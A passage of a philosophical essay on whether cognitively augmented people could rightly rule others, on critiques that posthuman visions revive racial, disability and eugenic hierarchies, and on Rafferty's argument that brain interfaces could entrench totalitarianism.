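Michael Gentzel answered Wikler in 2023 by defending what he calls cognitive "normals". He accepts that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict the liberties of incompetent ones, but denies that it allows enhanced people to do the same to normal adults. The obvious reason is that normal adults are still competent even if others are more so. A chess grandmaster, for example, isn't entitled to take over an amateur's game just because she would play it better.

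In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) argues that paternalism can be justified when a person falls below some level of competence and interfering would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. It isn't enough that the person interfering is better at making decisions.

This reply works if competence is a threshold, but Wikler was partly asking why the threshold should stay where it is. I think the best defence is to ask who made the bookkeeper's pension so difficult.

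Wikler, quoted by Streiffer, writes that ordinary people may be unable to "navigate the society that the cognitively-enhanced create for themselves". If so, the enhanced would have caused that inability, and they could not then use it to justify acting as ordinary people's guardians.

Modern societies have already built such a maze. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may manage well on a farm but need a lot of help in a large city full of forms and passwords. Anyone who uses the maze argument against the enhanced should also accept that today's majority owes such people simpler forms and more help than it usually gives them.

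Competence also doesn't have to be all or nothing. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people*, an older article whose title uses the language of its time, favours laws on limited guardianship, under which people lose control only of the decisions they can't make. Bromwich and Millum, in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, divide competence into two rights. The first is the power to change what others owe you, for example by giving consent. The second is a claim that others not overrule you for your own good. If a person can lack the first right and keep the second, an augmented society might refuse to let the bookkeeper sign a contract she can't understand and still have no right to tell her where to live.

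The bookkeeper might not need a guardian even for the contract. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, discuss assistants who help people with cognitive limitations to remember, deliberate and vote. They argue that this help can't secure equality for humans who lack self-consciousness, but they accept that it can benefit many others, and the bookkeeper's case is much easier. An AI adviser that explained the contract in plain language might be enough, provided it worked for her and not for the pension company.

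So Wikler's argument holds only if the gap in ability is enormous, the standard of competence rises with society's demands, and no help would let ordinary people meet that standard. Even then, it justifies protecting people from particular mistakes, but not ruling them.

### Whether augmented people would matter more

Moral status gives a being claims on how others treat it. It differs from competence, since a baby has no competence but has a full claim not to be killed. If augmentation raised moral status, enhanced people might be entitled to more protection than everyone else, whether or not their greater ability entitled them to rule.

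Allen Buchanan doubts that greater ability would justify greater authority. He treats personhood as a threshold, and holds that all persons have the same status. On his view, someone is a person if they can reason about what to do, hold others to account and be held to account, and think of themselves as having interests over time. Someone with more of these capacities would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being", he writes in a passage quoted in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan 2009). People already differ greatly in these capacities, yet most of us aren't tempted to rank them.

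McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about this, but he thinks the question shows that people's beliefs about everyone else are muddled. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee to save a human with its organs. Nobody would accept killing a human for this purpose, even one whose mental capacities had never been higher than the chimpanzee's. If capacities explain why humans matter more than chimpanzees, it is hard to see why this person is protected. If belonging to the human species explains it, human fetuses should have the same protection. Yet many people think abortion is often permissible, even when the fetus is conscious.

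McMahan then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most advanced animals. If capacities matter, he says, the belief that they stop mattering just above our own level looks suspiciously like self-interest or conceit. If species matters, supra-persons might be a different species and so have a different status. If neither matters, it is hard to explain why people are justified in treating animals as they do.

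McMahan supposes that killing one innocent person would be permissible only if this were the only way to save about 1,000 others from being murdered. If supra-persons had higher status, saving 900 of them might be enough to justify killing an ordinary person, while killing a supra-person might require saving 2,000 ordinary people.

McMahan thinks that more of the same abilities probably wouldn't be enough to produce this difference, but a new kind of ability might. One of his examples is a being that could experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from its own point of view. This could improve its moral thinking more than empathy improves ours. He admits that such speculations prove nothing. He has genetic enhancement in mind, but a link between brains seems a more likely source of this ability. A surgeon could then lower someone's moral status by removing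 the device, and a company could do it by cancelling a subscription. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to side with Buchanan, or at least to deny that moral status can depend on equipment.

Douglas (2013) thinks Buchanan's response fails, but offers another. He argues that enhancements that raised some beings' status might make it permissible to harm ordinary humans in more cases without making the overall distribution of protection across all beings any worse. That may be true, but it wouldn't reassure the humans who lost protection. Other philosophers would drop levels of status altogether. They think every being that can feel matters, and that differences in interests and capacities can justify different treatment without giving anyone higher status.

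These arguments also affect disabled people today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* calls this effect "philosophical blowback" from debates about animals and abortion. Many disability scholars reject any ranking of people by ability.

Even if supra-persons had higher moral status, that wouldn't give them authority. Moral status concerns what others may do to a being, not whether that being may give orders. A child's life counts for as much as a prime minister's, but the child can't set taxes. Similarly, if a supra-person's life counted for twice as much as ours, that would matter greatly when a lifeboat had only one place left, but it wouldn't entitle the supra-person to a second vote.

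### Sparrow on ruling by the good

Cleverness is a poor qualification for power, because a ruler can use it to rob people. A ruler who was reliably good would be harder to object to. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson hope that moral enhancement, which would make people fairer and more altruistic, could help prevent disasters such as climate change and terrorism with weapons of mass destruction.

Sparrow (2014), in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, argues that anyone who believes in political equality should be very suspicious of moral bioenhancement. Terrorists won't volunteer for treatment, so the programme would have to cover everybody, perhaps through the drinking water. People would respond to it differently, and scientists who could improve moral dispositions could presumably also measure whose had improved. Society would then have an identifiable group of morally better people.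 Sparrow doesn't think they would have higher moral status, but he does think they would have at least an initial claim to more political say.

He tests this claim against three accounts of why democracy is a good thing:

- On elite theories, ordinary voters can't really govern, and elections just let them choose between competing elites. Restricting office to the morally enhanced would leave that choice in place and might improve the candidates.
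- On epistemic theories, democracy is valuable because it tends to get the right answer. The enhanced might get it more often.
- On deliberative theories, laws should rest on reasons that have survived public debate. Since not everyone can take part equally in a large society, it might make sense to give more weight to people who are better at telling good moral arguments from bad ones.

The epistemic case for giving the enhanced more authority rests on assumptions about how independently people judge. If 1,001 voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 55 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. One enhanced ruler who is right 90 percent of the time would do worse. Sparrow replies that real voters don't judge independently, because they get their information from the same few media sources. But the enhanced would have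 the same problem if one programme had adjusted all their dispositions in the same way, because they would probably share its mistakes.

Good intentions also don't guarantee good decisions. Sparrow describes a judge who feels so much empathy for a defendant that she acquits him despite overwhelming evidence. A government of kind people could still ruin the economy. Sparrow notes that the case for giving such people power is strongest if they are cognitively enhanced as well.

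Sparrow rejects the objection that truly good people would refuse special powers, arguing that if their rule really were better for everyone, refusing would be wrong, and they would govern reluctantly, like the Guardians in Plato's *Republic*. A better objection is that equal votes help to keep the peace, because people may revolt if the state officially declares them worse than their neighbours. Sparrow treats this as an empirical question that nobody can settle in advance.

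Sparrow's more practical worry is that moral enhancement will fail but people will believe it has worked. Citizens disagree so much about what is right that it would be hard to prove that a supposedly enhanced minister was no better than before. Authoritarian rulers already claim that only they can be trusted with the nation, and a brain scan that appeared to confirm this would be very useful to them. So Sparrow's conditional argument is fairly strong, but it depends on a test of goodness that citizens have reason to trust. No such test exists, and those in power would have the most reason to fake one.

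### Being right and being in charge

Estlund calls rule by the wise "epistocracy". His best-known objection, developed in *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008), is that being right doesn't make someone the boss. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but he doesn't have to obey her. To have authority, an expert needs some reason beyond her knowledge why others must do as she says.

For Estlund, that reason must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Consider a proposal to give educated people extra votes. They may know more, but they don't come evenly from all parts of society, and it is reasonable to suspect that the group's uneven makeup biases its judgment. Estlund concludes that the extra votes would be wrong even if they led to better laws.

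The objection applies more strongly to augmented people. They would be the people who could get implants and who trusted the companies that made them, and everyone else could reasonably doubt whether they would judge fairly between the two groups.

Estlund doesn't think this settles the matter. In his 2019 paper he asks why justifying power to everyone matters so much if it means giving up much better and more just decisions. He thinks democracy leaves people subject to one another's power but makes that power symmetrical, so that nobody has legal power over someone who lacks the same power over them. This is close to the ideal of relational equality. But if a large enough gap in competence can justify overruling someone about their own life, perhaps it can also justify giving them less of a vote, as every democracy already does with children.

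It may even be easier to justify taking away the bookkeeper's vote than her control over her pension. Her investments mostly affect her, while her vote helps decide what happens to millions of other people, and Estlund thinks that people have a much weaker claim to exercise power over others than to run their own lives. The liberal reply to Wikler may therefore not protect political rights as well as personal ones.

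Estlund leaves room for a defense of equal votes. When a democracy makes everyone wear seat belts, it overrules people for their own good, but those who voted for the law must also obey it, and those who dislike it can vote to repeal it. This kind of paternalism keeps power symmetrical, so people can accept it without having to accept unequal votes. Estlund says this raises the question of whether equality of power should be harder to override, but he doesn't settle it.

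Comparing unaugmented adults with children may help to settle whether greater ability would justify greater authority. A child who can't vote at ten will vote at eighteen, and all the adults who exclude her were once excluded themselves. An unaugmented adult who was denied the vote would have no prospect of gaining it, and people born with the technology might never have been in his position. Permanent exclusion needs a much stronger justification than temporary exclusion, because the people excluded can never use the vote to correct those in charge.

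In the case Wikler describes, the enhanced are a majority and could win every election, so equal votes wouldn't be enough to protect ordinary people. They would need rights that no majority could remove. Estlund accepts that majority power has such limits in *Democratic Authority Within Limits* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He gives the example that a majority may not boil anyone in oil, though he finds it hard to say where the limits lie and why. Reason's libertarian critique of James Hughes also puts minority rights ahead of majority decisions, but the minority it defends is people who want to enhance themselves. The same principle would protect people who don't want to, if they later became the minority.

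Estlund's reply to rule by experts therefore still holds, but it assumes that being able to justify power to those who live under it matters more than making better decisions. That assumption is easier to accept if augmented people would run the railways slightly better than if they could prevent a nuclear war that ordinary voters were about to start. Estlund doesn't claim that democracy should prevail whatever the consequences.

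In most cases, though, the augmented could share their device instead of ruling. If their authority rests on a gap in competence that the device created, sharing it would close the gap. Similarly, parents would lose their claim to make a child's decisions if they could help her grow up but kept her dependent so that they could go on deciding for her. This argument doesn't cover people who turn the device down, like many of those in the underclass that Bognar describes. But if a state treated turning down an implant as a choice to give up the vote, whoever makes the implant could decide who can vote.

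## The critique that posthuman visions rebuild old hierarchies

Until 1965, several Southern US states required citizens to pass a literacy test to vote, and the officials who ran it could pass nearly every white applicant and fail nearly every Black one. Defenders of the tests said they kept government in competent hands. Many scholars of race, gender and disability read predictions about augmented humans with this kind of history in mind. They expect a new ranking of people by ability to put much the same people at the bottom as the old rankings did.

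Critics have several independent reasons for this view. Some argue that the "human" whom transhumanists want to surpass never included everybody. Others object to the hope of leaving the body behind, to the habit of ranking people by what they can do, or to transhumanism's descent from eugenics. Critics also disagree with each other and with some disabled people who use implants.

### Who counted as human

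The most ambitious historical argument comes from the Jamaican philosopher and novelist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter (2003), in *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom*, argues that Europeans have redefined the human twice since the Middle Ages, and that every definition came with a group of people who fell short of it. Her history runs roughly as follows:

1. Medieval Europeans thought of the true human being as a faithful Christian. Heretics, infidels and idolaters fell short.
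2. From the Renaissance on, European thinkers redefined the human as a rational being and the subject of a state. This freed laypeople from the Church's authority and helped to make modern science possible. But Europeans were also conquering the Americas and enslaving Africans, and they gave those peoples the place that heretics had held, as humans without proper reason. The Spanish theologian Ginés de Sepúlveda thought the difference was almost like the one between monkeys and men.
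3. In the nineteenth century, Europeans redefined the human again, this time in biological terms. They now ranked people of African descent as the least evolved.

Wynter calls the resulting figure "Man" and says that it "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself", so one group's picture of itself is taken as a description of the whole species.

She was writing about colonialism, not implants, but her history suggests a fourth step. If augmented people became the new standard of reason, ordinary people could end up where heretics and "savages" used to be. On her account, people define the human by contrast, so a higher standard requires a new group who fail to meet it.

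That claim goes much further than saying the old definitions left people out, and three historical cases can't prove it. Campaigners have also used the rational definition to argue for including people. Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792 that women have reason too, and should therefore have the education and rights that men claimed for themselves. Wynter answers that letting some people in may not help those at the bottom. She cites the sociologist Andrew Hacker, who observed that other groups have won acceptance as normal Americans partly by keeping their distance from Black people. Newly augmented people might likewise win acceptance by looking down on those without implants.

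The philosopher Rosi Braidotti (2013), in *The Posthuman*, finds the same figure in Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the drawing of a naked man with outstretched arms inside a circle and a square. He represents humanity's perfect proportions, but he is male, white, European and able-bodied. Braidotti says such an ideal becomes a standard for judging everyone else, so that being different comes to mean being worth less. *Transhumanism as Capitalist Continuity* (2025) makes the same charge against transhumanists. It argues that their supposedly universal enhanced person is in practice affluent, able-bodied, Western and male, and that corporations would own this person. The charge probably fits the people who wrote most of the early manifestos, but a narrow group can want something that nearly everyone wants, such as a longer healthy life.

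These critics agree that the old picture of the human was too narrow, but they disagree about what to do with it. Braidotti is an anti-humanist, though she admits that anti-humanists still rely on humanist ideals and names freedom as her favourite. Wynter wants a new humanism, according to Diversity Reading List's *The Re-Enchantment of Humanism*. *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026) describes a third project, which keeps questioning humanism without trying to supersede the human.

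In *Animal*, Zakiyyah Iman Jackson (2013) argues that posthumanists themselves attacked European Man but kept European standards of reason for judging the attack. They also tended to trace their ideas to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, although the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire had challenged European Man fifteen years before him. In her later book, discussed in the Critical Posthumanism Network's *Animality and Blackness*, Jackson argues that ideas about race and gender are central to how people distinguish humans from animals. So a theorist who attacks that distinction without discussing race overlooks much of what sustains it.

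Jackson also reports the philosopher Lewis Gordon's remark that the dominant group can give up humanism because everybody already presumes that its members are human. A professor with secure rights can treat "human" as an outdated category, but a refugee can't if being human is her only claim on a foreign government. This is a problem for Braidotti, and also for Hughes, who would base citizenship on personhood rather than on being human.

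If engineers design for a narrow sort of human, their devices should work worst for people who don't fit it. Headsets that read brain waves through the scalp are an example. Their electrodes need close contact with the skin, and coarse, curly hair pushes them away, so recordings from many Black volunteers are poor. In 2020, Arnelle Etienne and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed that braiding the hair into cornrows and using clips shaped to fit between the braids gave much better contact. The fix was simple, but the problem had been neglected for decades after scientists began recording human brain waves in the 1920s. This suggests that the exclusion comes from a bias in who designs the equipment and is not inherent in the technology.

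The most careful test of Wynter's ideas concerns research on AI safety, which is relevant here because Musk calls AI safety Neuralink's main long-term objective. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Serena Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The study lists in advance the results that would count against its reading of Wynter. One was that papers about racial harm would describe it as a safety problem, but only three of the 254 papers that focused on race used the language of safety. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named Black communities.

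This is partly because only 11 percent of safety papers refer to harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of AI ethics papers. But if the safety papers that do mention such harm had dealt with race as often as the ethics papers, about 19 of them would have treated it as more than a passing detail, but only two did. Some of the remaining gap comes from Silva's definitions, which assigned most work on social bias to ethics from the start, as Silva acknowledges. The most telling finding, which doesn't depend on those definitions, is that several papers show that safety measures such as toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English, yet still present this as a matter of ethics.

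All this fits Wynter's account, but it fits equally well with the more mundane explanation that two groups of researchers have divided up the work and seldom read each other. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of merger programmes, although it would be fairly easy to tally who the engineers test their devices on.

### Leaving the body behind

Uploading assumes that a mind could run on any suitable machine. N. Katherine Hayles, a scholar of literature and science, thinks this idea grew out of a misuse of the word "information". In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she criticized the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined a robot surgeon copying a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer.

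The mathematician Claude Shannon measured the information in a message by how improbable the message was, deliberately leaving out its meaning. By his measure, a page of random letters contains more information than a love letter of the same length. The measure was useful to telephone engineers, whose lines had to carry any message. Hayles argues that later writers applied it to consciousness, though it has no place for meaning, context or bodies.

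She connects this to hierarchy through earlier liberal philosophers, who treated the body as something a person has rather than is. That let them describe a universal self with no sex or race. Someone whose body has never caused him trouble finds such a self easy to believe in, but a woman who can't legally vote because of her sex is less likely to think her body is irrelevant. The promise that uploads would escape their bodies repeats this way of thinking, since whoever builds them must still decide what counts as the real person and what to leave out.

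Hayles returned to the subject in Metanexus' *H-*, where she admits that she had naively expected her book to end transhumanism. A reply for IEET objects that she never established her case against uploading. The reply seems right, because someone can think a mind could run on a computer without relying on Shannon's information theory. They can say that a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, and that an emulation reproducing all those effects, perhaps with a simulated body, would have a mind too. This argument may be wrong, but it doesn't depend on a misreading of Shannon. Hayles's objection is stronger against people who say that a person simply is information and treat that as settled science.

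Hayles's political complaint is that transhumanists write about individuals overcoming their limits and say little about who would get the technology. She overlooks Hughes, who had already published a book on the subject. But Hayles is less hostile to transhumanism than many of her allies, and she calls its view that humans and their tools have always shaped each other virtually irrefutable.

She thinks science fiction writers have handled the social questions better, and one of her examples shows how a hierarchy could form among people who don't believe in ranks. In Nancy Kress's "Beggars in Spain", some parents pay for genetic changes that free their children from the need to sleep. The Sleepless study while others are in bed, pull far ahead and face growing resentment. Many of them believe that a good society rests on contracts between people who each have something to offer. One asks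 his friend Leisha whether she would give money to a beggar in Spain. When she says yes, he raises the number of beggars to a thousand, arguing that contracts break down when most people have nothing to trade. Leisha eventually decides that people should help those who can't repay them, but other Sleepless could abandon the rest of humanity while sincerely believing that everyone has an equal right to make a contract.

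If Hayles is right about minds, a disembodied copy would lose something essential. Nobody can test that until someone makes a copy. Current implants can shift or become surrounded by scar tissue, which shows that bodies are difficult to work with but doesn't show that minds need them.

### Ranking people by ability

Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist and disability scholar who was born without legs, argues that enhancement would make unenhanced people disabled. The bookkeeper who couldn't manage a pension designed for people with implants is an example, since she was not disabled when she learned her trade. Wolbring uses "ableism" to mean prizing certain abilities and treating people without them as deficient. Medicine usually judges ability by what is typical of the species. Wolbring thinks transhumanists judge it by whatever technology can achieve, so that everyone is deficient until they upgrade.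 People who can't afford the upgrade would become a new class of disabled people, and those who were already disabled would fall further behind.

In *The Bioethics of Enhancement* (2016), Melinda Hall criticises philosophers such as Bostrom and Savulescu for treating disabled bodies as the problem, which draws attention away from how societies treat disabled people. She argues that this does damage before any device arrives. Suppose a man who uses a wheelchair can't get into a town hall that has only steps. If his legs are seen as the problem, he is left waiting for a better implant when the council could build a ramp this year. Alison Kafer argues in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013) that people tend to imagine a good future as one without disability and assume that everyone agrees.

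Outsiders often misjudge disabled people's lives. In a 1999 study, the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people and found that just over half of those with serious and lasting disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. That doesn't make it wrong to raise abilities. A woman who takes folic acid in pregnancy to prevent spina bifida can also campaign for ramps without inconsistency. So whether enhancement harms disabled people today depends on whether talk of cures reduces support for access. Hall and Kafer make that plausible but don't measure it.

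Some critics of hierarchy see promise in merging with machines. Donna Haraway, a biologist who became a feminist theorist, made the cyborg a political figure in her 1985 manifesto. In a passage quoted in Cookie Jar, she wanted a picture "indebted to socialist and feminist principles of design". She hoped the cyborg, part organism and part machine, would make it harder to believe in pure categories, such as the natural woman or the rational man, which people had used to justify ruling others. She knew that real cyborgs came mostly from armies and corporations, but thought they might turn against their makers.

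Kafer likes much of this but objects to the role it gives disabled people. Haraway suggested that severely disabled people might have the most intense experience of joining with machines, and Kafer complains that she didn't ask what the machines cost or what their users thought of them. Using a ventilator doesn't make someone a radical, so Kafer would rather call disabled people cyborgs for their political alliances than for their equipment.

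Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, wanted to be a cyborg in a much more ordinary sense. An accident at a lake in 2016 paralysed him from the neck down, and for eight years he used a stick in his mouth to operate a screen. Vance reports that he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, hoped the experiment would help other people, and wanted to play video games. He knew the first implant would be the worst one the company ever made. His main fear was that it would hurt his mother if the surgery went wrong.

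Arbaugh's account is hard to reconcile with the view that such devices mainly express contempt for disabled people. Yet he also said of his life before the implant, "I just draw in resources and give nothing out." Hall would probably see this as the ranking she objects to, applied by a disabled man to himself. His family had little money and cared for him themselves, so a country that paid for carers might have spared him some of that feeling. But a carer couldn't let him move a chess piece by himself again. He is also only one user, and a famous one, whom the company chose for its first trial.

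If Wolbring is right, employers and governments will do less for people without interfaces as interfaces spread. Too few people have interfaces to test this, but the cochlear implant, which gives many deaf people some hearing, may offer a comparison. Many deaf people feared that sign language would die out, and the US National Association of the Deaf opposed implants for children in 1991, though it took a more accepting position in 2000. A proper test would compare places where implants spread early with places where they spread late, and check whether schools and public services cut back on signing.

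### Huxley, eugenics and the elite

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest charge. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, they argue that the race to build human-level AI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that old attitudes such as racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement, and that the systems it builds centralise power. Globaia, which has turned the paper into a guide for general readers, notes that many people who work on AI don't know about these connections, so the charge concerns the ideas behind the project rather than each engineer's beliefs.

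Julian Huxley's 1957 essay "Transhumanism" is the critics' most obvious evidence, though it is ambiguous. The essay says the world should aim for quality of people rather than mere quantity and calls for a concerted policy on population, and Huxley became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after it appeared. But he wanted the species to transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity", not just an individual here and there. Farman points out that the essay contains no predictions about machines or breeding technology. It is mostly about the inner life, for which Huxley wanted "techniques of spiritual development".

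Farman also describes Huxley's outlook as a strange combination of socialism and evolutionary biology. If transhumanism inherited his eugenics, it could equally have inherited his socialism, and a transhumanist like Hughes could claim to be Huxley's true heir. Among later developments, Farman lists a transgender version of transhumanism from the inventor Martine Rothblatt and proposals for a Black transhuman liberation theology. Neither fits easily with the view that the movement descends from eugenics.

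Later transhumanist writing is better evidence of continuity. In 2002, Bostrom's list of threats to humanity's future included "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children. This was a central worry of the old eugenicists. Bostrom didn't propose to stop anyone from having children, and he expected genetic engineering to arrive long before the problem became serious. But he kept the assumption that a population can be ranked by intelligence and that the ranking matters for survival.

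Gebru and Torres's other claim, that the movement serves a narrow elite, doesn't depend on the movement's ancestry. A writer in Truthdig asks why the billionaires who control superintelligence would let masses of poor people join their digital utopia, and predicts that 99 percent of humanity would be left out. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines how AI executives talk and describes a doctrine that technological change is inherently progress and the best way to solve problems. It counts transhumanism among the doctrine's expressions. People who believe this would probably rather sell implants than change a tax system, but a study of speeches can't show who will get the implants.

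The first users have been people with paralysis recruited for trials, not the elite the theory predicts, and Arbaugh's family wasn't well off. Critics can reply that poor and powerless people have often borne the risks of treatments that later benefited richer people. In the 1840s, the Alabama surgeon J. Marion Sims developed an operation for childbirth injuries by practising on enslaved women. Arbaugh consented, which those women could not do, and that difference is enormous, but early volunteers still take the greatest risks for the least capable device. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to track who benefits once healthy people can buy the device.

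### Whether choice makes the difference

The usual reply to the charge of eugenics is that transhumanists want people to choose. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many of them poor, disabled or Black, and most had no real say in it. An adult who asks for an implant is in a very different position. Implants also aren't inherited, so they can't serve the aim of eugenics, which was to improve a population through breeding.

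Gebru and Torres distinguish a first wave of eugenics, which controlled who had children, from a second wave, which relies on new technology and individual choice. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) reports that they find attempts to deny the connection dubious. Gebru and Torres are right that free choices can produce a ranking. If every parent privately chooses a child who will be tall, clever and pale, the result may look much like that of a state breeding programme. Still, a ranking that people can ignore is much less dangerous than one that the police enforce, and calling both eugenics makes this easy to forget.

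Another reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson, who gave statistics its standard measure of correlation, was a committed eugenicist, but that doesn't make the measure wrong. This reply defeats any argument that infers from Huxley's politics alone that enhancement is bad. It is weaker against the claim that a movement's leaders still hold some of its founders' attitudes. Origins are some evidence for that claim, but a survey of the leaders' attitudes would be much better, and none of these critics has done one.

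The neuroscientist and philosopher Anders Sandberg gives the most constructive answer. In a 2001 essay he defends "morphological freedom", the right to change one's own body or leave it alone. It would protect both a transgender woman who wants surgery and a deaf man who doesn't want an implant. Sandberg thinks minorities have the most to gain from such a right, because majorities try to make them normal. This is a strong reply to the claim that transhumanism leads naturally to compulsory improvement, since forced sterilisation clearly violates morphological freedom.

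It is a weaker reply to Wolbring, because a right to refuse stops a doctor from operating on someone who says no but doesn't oblige an employer to hire that person. The bookkeeper would be free to turn down an implant but unable to find work. To protect her, a society would also need laws against discrimination based on whether someone has an implant, and perhaps a duty to keep pensions, forms and workplaces usable with or without one. Sandberg's right doesn't rule out such laws, but libertarian transhumanists would dislike many of them.

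A right over one's own body also depends on the state respecting it. In 1927, Carrie Buck, a young woman whom Virginia had confined to an institution as "feeble-minded", asked the US Supreme Court to stop the state from sterilising her. The United States had a written constitution and was not a dictatorship, but the court ruled against her by eight votes to one.

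## The case that brain interfaces would strengthen authoritarian rule

Jack Rafferty (2021), who co-founded a charity that works on lead poisoning, argues that brain-computer interfaces could let a government find out what people really think of it and make them think well of it. Virginia's officials could sterilize Carrie Buck against her will, but they could do neither of these things. A dictatorship that used both powers might never fall. Democracies would still collapse from time to time, so over the centuries more and more of the world would end up under permanent dictatorship.

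Rafferty is concerned with advanced devices that read thoughts and stimulate the brain, and he thinks something like a cochlear implant is very unlikely to pose this danger. He worries in particular about totalitarianism, which goes further than ordinary dictatorship by demanding complete submission from everybody, even in what they believe.

### How dictatorships end

Part of the argument comes from an Econlib post (2005) by the economist Bryan Caplan, who asked whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived for some deep reason or just by luck. Hitler's regime lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. Caplan concluded that a regime lasts only if it can find committed successors, which is hard while freer countries exist. Future leaders have to know about those countries to avoid falling behind them, and what they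 learn weakens their faith in the system. He wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

According to Rafferty, Caplan's 2008 book chapter identifies brain scanning as one such technology. A regime could scan its officials for sceptical thoughts before promoting them. In a passage reprinted in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan suggests that a regime could instead screen or breed for loyal genes, so that "closet skeptics" would hardly ever reach the top. He gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also wrote on Econlib (2008) that anyone who feared for their own future because of the chapter was taking him too seriously.

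Rafferty goes further than Caplan by imagining devices that run all the time in the whole population and can stimulate the brain as well as read it. Cameras and phone taps record what people do and say, so an official who carefully hides his doubts can escape detection. An interface that picked up his feelings along with the thoughts that prompted them could reveal how he felt about the leader. Stimulation could then hurt him whenever he had a disloyal thought, suppress his anger, or make him feel affection when he heard the leader's name. The police could implant a device in a captured rebel and have her willingly lead them to her friends. Rafferty writes that a government like this would "need only turn up the dial", so it wouldn't need to appease anybody.

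Caplan thought totalitarianism would be stable only if it covered the whole world, so that nobody had a better country to envy. Rafferty thinks brain interfaces would remove that requirement, because people whose interfaces kept them from feeling envy wouldn't be tempted by life elsewhere. Nuclear weapons would keep out invaders. Ordinary dictators would also have a strong reason to become totalitarian, because doing so would now help them survive.

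### Rafferty's estimates

In a 2020 forum post that preceded the paper, Rafferty gave a cautious and a less cautious estimate of the risk for the next hundred years, each calculated by multiplying five probabilities.

| What has to happen | Cautious | Less cautious | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced interfaces become widespread | 70% | 85% | Surveys of interface researchers, and a guess that interfaces are easier to build than human-level AI |
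| Some government controls its people with them | 30% | 70% | Many authoritarian states exist, and they would benefit |
| Such rule spreads to every major power | 5% | 10% | Nuclear weapons deter conquest, and a century is short |
| It reaches nearly everyone | 90% | 95% | Regimes that hold the major powers could absorb the rest |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% | Hardly anyone could rebel |
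| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% | |

Rafferty spread Caplan's 5 percent evenly over ten centuries, or 0.5 percent per century, and concluded that even his own cautious figure would almost double the risk. But Caplan's estimate already included the effects of all future technology, so it can't serve as the risk without interfaces.

The 70 percent figure also looks weaker now. In a 2011 survey, 86 percent of interface researchers expected devices for healthy users to be on sale within ten years. Meditation headbands did reach the shops, but no device that can read a political opinion has. The guess that interfaces would be easier than human-level AI looks weaker still, since AI has advanced much faster than implants. A researcher from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute disputed that guess in a reply to the post and expected AI to come first.

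Rafferty had little confidence in the exact figures but moderate confidence that they were right to within a factor of ten. He left them out of the published paper, where he asks other researchers for better ones.

### If dictatorships stopped falling

The paper's long-run claim doesn't depend on those estimates, and a simple model shows how it works. Suppose that each year a fixed share *f* of free states become dictatorships and a fixed share *r* of dictatorships become free. The mix stabilizes when equal numbers move each way, so the long-run share of free states is *r* / (*f* + *r*).

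If 0.5 percent of free states become dictatorships each year and 1 percent of dictatorships become free, two thirds of states are free in the long run. If interfaces cut the second rate to 0.1 percent, only one sixth are. If dictatorships never become free, every free state eventually becomes a dictatorship, but about 61 percent of the states that were free at the start are still free after 100 years, and 8 percent after 500. The next table starts with half of all states free, which is roughly today's situation.

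| Dictatorships that recover each year | Free after 100 years | Free after 500 years | Free in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 35% | 18% | 17% |
| None | 30% | 4% | 0% |

The rates are invented, but they illustrate why Rafferty's argument doesn't require perfect mind control. Most of the damage in the first century comes from cutting the recovery rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and cutting it further to zero adds little. So a critic can't refute the argument by pointing out that implants sometimes fail. But his most striking claim, that every country ends up as a dictatorship, does require the recovery rate to be exactly zero for many centuries.

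Democracies could use the technology too. If it also made free states ten times less likely to fall, two thirds of states would again be free in the long run, because that share depends only on the ratio of the two rates. The Oxford researcher suggested that this might happen if soldiers swore to defend the constitution while an open inspection of their implants confirmed that they meant it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, similarly says that lie detection could help rival groups trust each other. Honest officers would protect against coups, but a country that scans its army for loyalty has built much of what a future dictator would need.

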